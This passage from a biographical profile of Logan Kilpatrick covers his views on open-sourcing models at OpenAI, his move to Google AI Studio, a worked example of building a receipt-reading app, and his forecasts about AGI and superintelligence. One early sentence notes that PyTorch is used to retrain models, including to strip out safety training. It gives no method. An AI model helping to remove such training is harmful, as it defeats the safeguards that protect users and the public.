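This is compatible with his earlier support for the open release of programming languages and research tools, because he objected to releasing GPT-4 over the harm it could do. He was less convincing when he said that the risk of open-sourcing PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was "non-existent". People use PyTorch to train and retrain models, including to remove safety training. Its benefits may easily outweigh that risk, but then the question is how large the risk is for each technology, and the line between tools and models is less sharp than he suggested.

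He also argued that openness is a wide spectrum and that OpenAI was open in its own way, since any developer could use its API and prices kept falling. That describes access, but an API doesn't let people inspect or change the model, or keep using it if the supplier withdraws it.

Supporters of open release mostly object to the control that closed models give to companies. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries argues that people would have to use models behind "corporate firewalls" and accept the owner's decisions about what they may do or say. This doesn't refute Kilpatrick's point about safety training, and someone who accepts both arguments has to decide whether misuse by many people is worse than control by a few companies. The dispute was very public by the time Kilpatrick left. In March 2024, Confino reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires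 bicker* on an argument that included the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

OpenAI later moved somewhat towards open release. Fortune (2025) reported on its plan for a model whose weights developers could use and modify. Likely reasons were competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open models, and business customers' demand for more flexibility and transparency. Kilpatrick had only ruled out open release where OpenAI couldn't do it safely, so the plan doesn't by itself contradict him.

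### Agency, urgency and the board crisis

Rachitsky asked him how OpenAI released products so quickly, and Kilpatrick credited the people it hired. He said agency and urgency would be the top two qualities he looked for in new hires. By agency he meant that someone who hears about a customer's problem starts solving it without first getting 50 colleagues to agree.

That also describes how he liked to work. This approach had gone less well in the Julia community, where users resented his announcement that their help channel would close. He told Scaling DevTools that OpenAI's culture of just getting things out conflicted with having so many people watching, and that when the API failed, hundreds or thousands of businesses could stop working. He had become more cautious about what he said and published.

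In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Kilpatrick was away on what was supposed to be the company's first proper break since ChatGPT's launch. He said he was shocked, because he trusted Altman and many employees had never heard of a dispute between the board and the leadership. He flew to San Francisco the following week and was surprised to find everyone back at work on Monday morning. He was glad the crisis had come early, because he thought a similar one five or ten years later could do much more damage.

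### Departure

Kilpatrick left OpenAI in March 2024, after about fifteen months, and announced the next month that he was joining Google, according to Quartz. He told the podcast The Next Wave that rapid growth had changed how OpenAI worked and that he had fewer chances to do hands-on work and make a significant difference, as summarised that May in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level*. The article also covered several safety researchers who had left, one of whom said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, but none of the reasons it gave for Kilpatrick's departure concerned safety.

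He had sounded happier about the growth while he was still at OpenAI. Early in 2024 he told Scaling DevTools that the company had changed "in many ways for the better", because a small team no longer had to refuse almost every request. Both accounts can be true, since having more colleagues meant more work got done but less of it depended on him. After leaving, he told Habib that the early environment seemed nearly impossible to recreate.

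His figures for that growth are hard to reconcile. In early 2024 he told Cerebral Valley that OpenAI had "like 800" employees, but he later told Analytics India Magazine that it had 100 when he joined and about 1,500 when he left. If the 800 and the 1,500 were both right, the staff would have nearly doubled in about two months. The 800 is more reliable for early 2024, since he gave it at the time and it is close to the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had during the board crisis. The 1,500 may come from a later date.

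Google was also an odd destination for someone who missed working at a small company. Kilpatrick had put its staff at around 200,000 when he compared it with OpenAI, but he told Analytics India Magazine that joining Google had felt like going back to "that 200 person startup". He had just said that OpenAI was half that size when he arrived.

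## What has he done at Google, and what has he said there about AGI?

At the start of April 2024, a few weeks after leaving OpenAI, Kilpatrick announced on LinkedIn that he was joining Google. According to Quartz, he was to lead AI Studio and help with Gemini. He promised to make Google "the best home for developers building with AI". AI Studio had no revenue then and belonged to Google Labs, which tries out experimental products.

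The tool was only about a year old. *Explaining AI Studio* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google announced it in March 2023 as MakerSuite and at first gave access only to selected developers. Google renamed it AI Studio that December and began offering its Gemini Pro model there for free. Developers could send up to 60 requests a minute, which Google said was 20 times what other free services allowed.

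### From a test prompt to a working app

Suppose a developer wants an app that reads photographs of receipts. She signs in to AI Studio with her Google account and opens the Playground, a page with a text box and a panel of settings. She picks a Gemini model, uploads a receipt and asks for the shop, the date and the total. The model replies in a chatty paragraph that her app couldn't easily use, so she turns on structured output, which makes it fill in the same named fields every time. It then reads "4/5" as 5 April instead of 4 May, so she adds a standing instruction that the day comes first.

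Once the results for several receipts are correct, she presses "Get code", and AI Studio turns her prompt and settings into code in the programming language she chooses. She then presses "Get API key" to get a key for her project, and puts the code and the key into her own program. The program can now send each new photograph to the Gemini API and store the three fields it returns.

Since October 2025, she has also been able to skip the programming by describing the app in Build mode and having AI Studio write it. If she dislikes a button, she can highlight it and ask for a change.

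Google charges developers by the token, a small unit of text, image or video, and offers some models free. Rijo points out that, as of October 2026, Google used what people sent on the free tier to improve its products, but didn't do so with paid requests. A developer who handles other people's receipts therefore has a reason to pay even if her app is small.

Google also sells its models through Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service aimed at companies. It takes longer to set up because the developer has to configure a cloud project, billing and permissions, but it gives her employer more control over who uses the models and how. The Gemini app is a finished chatbot for the public. It can read a receipt for a user, but the user can't build a product on it.

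### The move to DeepMind, and his titles

AI Studio moved from Labs to Google Cloud, and then to Google DeepMind. Kilpatrick announced the move to DeepMind on X on 9 January 2025, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind* (2025). TechCrunch's *Google folds more AI teams into DeepMind* reported it at the time, and his CV also gives January. Business Insider's 2025 profile of him dates the move to May, which is almost certainly too late. The error may come from his promotion to group product manager, which his CV dates to May.

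He wrote that the move would "accelerate the research to developer pipeline". His team now works in the same organisation as the people who train the models, so it should hear about new models earlier and pass on developers' complaints more easily. He told The Deep View, an AI newsletter with a podcast, that part of his job is to help make sure the Gemini models are good.

He has changed jobs less often than his titles suggest. He joined Google as a senior product manager, and TechCrunch still called him that on 20 May 2025. The programme for AI:AM, a live discussion that December, lists him as group product manager. The Deep View and Google Cloud's conference site call him a member of technical staff, a title that AI laboratories give to people of very different seniority. Google's staff page calls him "product lead", which is the most informative title because it describes what he does.

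By May 2026 Kilpatrick's team also ran Kaggle, a Google site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate models. Kaggle has a "game arena" where AI models play games as a rough test of progress toward AGI.

In August 2026, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis announced changes in DeepMind's leadership above Kilpatrick (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). His own role seems not to have changed, since Google still listed him as product lead in late November.

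### Building for people who don't program

AI Studio originally helped programmers write code to use elsewhere. On 26 October 2025, Google rebuilt it around vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined the term that February. The new version included an "I'm Feeling Lucky" button for people who wanted to build something but didn't have an idea.

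Other releases were mainly for programmers. Kilpatrick co-wrote updates that brought the models into one playground and let applications check answers against Google Maps, according to AI Engineer. At Google's I/O conference in May 2026, AI Studio gained native Android apps, connections to Google's office software and one-click publishing to Google's servers. Google also released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model that Kilpatrick called its best so far. He later announced its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

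Kilpatrick told The Deep View that AI Studio should take someone from nothing to a working app without them seeing any code, and that nobody should build a "trillion dollar business" on the result, at least initially. Google's tool for professional programmers is Antigravity, which lets an engineer direct AI agents through a program of a million lines, with safeguards against breaking it. Users can export a project from AI Studio to Antigravity if it becomes serious.

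On Alphabet's earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, Pichai said that active users of Kilpatrick's products, AI Studio and the Gemini API, had grown by more than 200% since the start of the year, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini*. The number of users had more than tripled, but the percentage doesn't show how many there were. By June 2026, people were making 1.2 million apps a week in AI Studio. In an interview that month, Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick said they had built 350,000 Android apps in about a week. Google's August 2026 figure of more than 950 million monthly users is for the Gemini app, which his team doesn't run.

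The counts of apps also don't show how many of them anyone used more than once. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang asked whether any vibe-coded app had taken off in an app store, Kilpatrick said he didn't personally know anyone who had managed it. He thought many of the Android apps were for their makers' own use. His first was a gardening app, which he made while planting trees in his backyard. An app like that can be worth making for one person, so a lack of hits doesn't mean the tool has failed.

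He wants AI Studio to do more than that, though. His team's half-serious slogan is "prompt to profitable company", and he compares AI Studio to YouTube, which let people without a television channel find an audience. He expected everyone to be able to create software in 12 to 18 months. When his interviewer, Sabrina Ortiz, pointed out that most people with a camera don't become successful YouTubers, he answered that some will. He also said a business needs pricing, marketing and customer support, which have nothing to do with writing software. Those will matter more if software becomes that easy to make, and so far AI Studio helps much less with them than with writing software.

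He told Sequoia that startups were putting too much effort into "harnesses", the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of a long task. He expected models to do most of this themselves within about a year. Huang objected that companies build their own harnesses so they can switch model suppliers. Kilpatrick replied that a good general model should work with any harness, and proposed a benchmark to test that. His reply only partly answers her, because a company that relies on Google's built-in harness still has to replace that harness if it switches to another supplier. OpenAI's Assistants API, which he had promoted two years earlier, created a similar dependence.

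### Google's voice on X

Business Insider's 2025 profile presented Kilpatrick as Google's main voice to developers on X. It reported praise for him, complaints that Google's AI products were confusing, and his replies. By May 2026 he had more than 320,000 followers on X. He told The Deep View that he had the "DNA of being a customer service agent". He said that at a company of Google's size, responsibility for a fault may be spread over many people, and that answering people directly let him get past this. He had run into such faults himself as a Google user.

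This works less well as the number of users grows, and he admitted that he doesn't "scale infinitely". In the developer-forum thread *Massive Regression*, users complained that AI Studio no longer showed Gemini's detailed reasoning, which helps when testing a prompt. The developer with the receipts, for example, could have used it to find out why the model mistook 4 May for 5 April. A Gemini API product manager replied, naming Kilpatrick among the colleagues who cared about feedback, and conceded that their slow answers could look like "radio silence". The manager said the team had been releasing preview models as quickly as it could to get developers' reactions early.

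Kilpatrick said Google doesn't make him get his posts approved all the time. He thinks a large company dilutes its story by passing it through too many people, and he tries not to abuse the communications staff's trust. His posts are still publicity, and they are sometimes effective. In 2024, a cryptic post about tokens led to speculation that Gemini 2.0 was coming, Analytics India Magazine reported.

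He can be frank about Google's weaknesses. When Huang told him that her developer friends were split between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and that she heard of few using Gemini, he called this "not unreasonable". He said that Gemini 3 had seemed to put Google ahead in December 2025, but that attention had moved to coding agents within weeks. He added that Google had learned how hard it is to train a model for long programming jobs without a product that people use for them, and had built Antigravity partly for that reason. He was confident that Google would catch up.

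### A straight shot to superintelligence

On 30 December 2024, Kilpatrick wrote on X, "Straight shot to ASI is looking more and more probable by the month". He added that this was "what Ilya saw". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) without releasing other products first.

Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"* (2025) reported that Kilpatrick had previously thought this plan was unlikely to work. He reasoned that a company with products can use its revenue and what it learns from customers to improve its next model, and that rivals then struggle to catch up. He had defended OpenAI's products in much the same way in early 2024.

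He changed his mind because of results from test-time compute, which means giving a model more computing time when it answers. The model can use that time to work through a problem in steps, correct mistakes and try other methods. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had recently shown how much this could help. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours.

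The same article reports that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute, so accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*), where *C* is the amount of compute and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 10 percentage points, ten times as much compute raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original amount. The gains are predictable, but each takes far more compute than the last. They were good evidence that models would get better at problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence for a straight shot to ASI, which would also have to be far better than people at most other intellectual work.

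Kilpatrick also expected AGI to arrive without a dramatic turning point. He wrote that it would probably "look a lot like a product release", with several similar systems on the market soon afterwards, and he thought this was likely the best outcome for humanity. This fits poorly with the straight shot, in which a company builds ASI without releasing anything on the way. The public would have no earlier products to get used to, and competitors may have less chance to keep up.

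### Superintelligence one field at a time

By June 2026 he expected progress to be more uneven. He told Sequoia that AI coding was so good that it "does kind of feel like narrow superintelligence", meaning superhuman ability in one field, though he said this depended on the measure used. He expected the same to happen in other fields before AGI, and called the result "jagged superintelligence". He named mathematics, finance and science as candidates, because progress is faster where a computer can verify the answer. Tests can check whether a program works, for example, and a model can learn from thousands of attempts if each one is reliably marked right or wrong. Finance fits this less well than mathematics, since a bad investment can make money by luck.

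The two statements are consistent, because a system that is superhuman only at coding isn't ASI, but his emphasis had changed. In 2024 he was impressed by a general method and thought a laboratory might not need products on the way to ASI. In 2026 he expected progress field by field, and when he explained Google's trouble with coding agents, he gave products more importance than he had in 2024. He also said that talk of AGI wasn't worthwhile if it distracted people from what the technology could already do. His DeepMind colleagues have used the more conventional order, with AGI before ASI. "From AGI to ASI" is a paper by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and 13 others, as *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* reports.

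Huang asked whether good coding models would speed up AI research and so lead to still better models. Kilpatrick said this seemed obviously true, but joked that he might have drunk too much Kool-Aid. A participant in the online discussion *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* was much more sceptical, arguing that computing power limits machine-learning experiments more than engineers' time does. The participant cited Sutskever's view that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. If a project needs one week of programming and four weeks on a large cluster of chips, AI that does the programming instantly only shortens the project from five weeks to four.

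Another participant in the same discussion was more optimistic, and thought it reasonably likely that scaling up existing methods would soon increase the labour going into AI research tenfold. That might help researchers find methods that need less computing, but ten times the labour need not produce ten times the progress. Kilpatrick's examples fit the sceptic's view fairly well. Google had built its Gemini app for the Mac faster than any of its previous Mac apps, but people still decided which large training runs to start, because each used so many chips.

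One of his smaller forecasts gives some reason to be cautious about his dates. In October 2025 he predicted that everyone would be able to vibe code video games by the end of the year. When Huang asked in 2026 whether that had come true, Kilpatrick said "It feels close", and moved the date for a really fun game to the end of 2026. He said that models could write the code but were still poor at making sprites, the small images that move around the screen, and that a good game needed someone with taste to put the parts together.

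### Investments, podcast and Wharton

Kilpatrick also invests in startups. He wrote on his personal website that he backs developer tools and applications that use AI. Lessie, an automated profile, puts the total at more than 50 companies but names none of them. Kilpatrick himself has named Replit, which makes an online tool for writing software. He announced on his 2022 profile that he had joined its "Crowd SAFE" round, in which many small investors pay now for a right to shares later. Replit has since become a major vibe-coding company, so if he still has the stake, he owns part of a competitor to AI Studio.

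He has also co-hosted a podcast about AI, *Around the Prompt*, with Nolan Fortman. His fellowship at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, probably dates from his first months at Google. His profile on The Org lists the fellowship without dates, alongside his posts as senior product manager at Google and president of NumFOCUS. According to his CV, he held those two posts at the same time only between April 2024 and January 2025.
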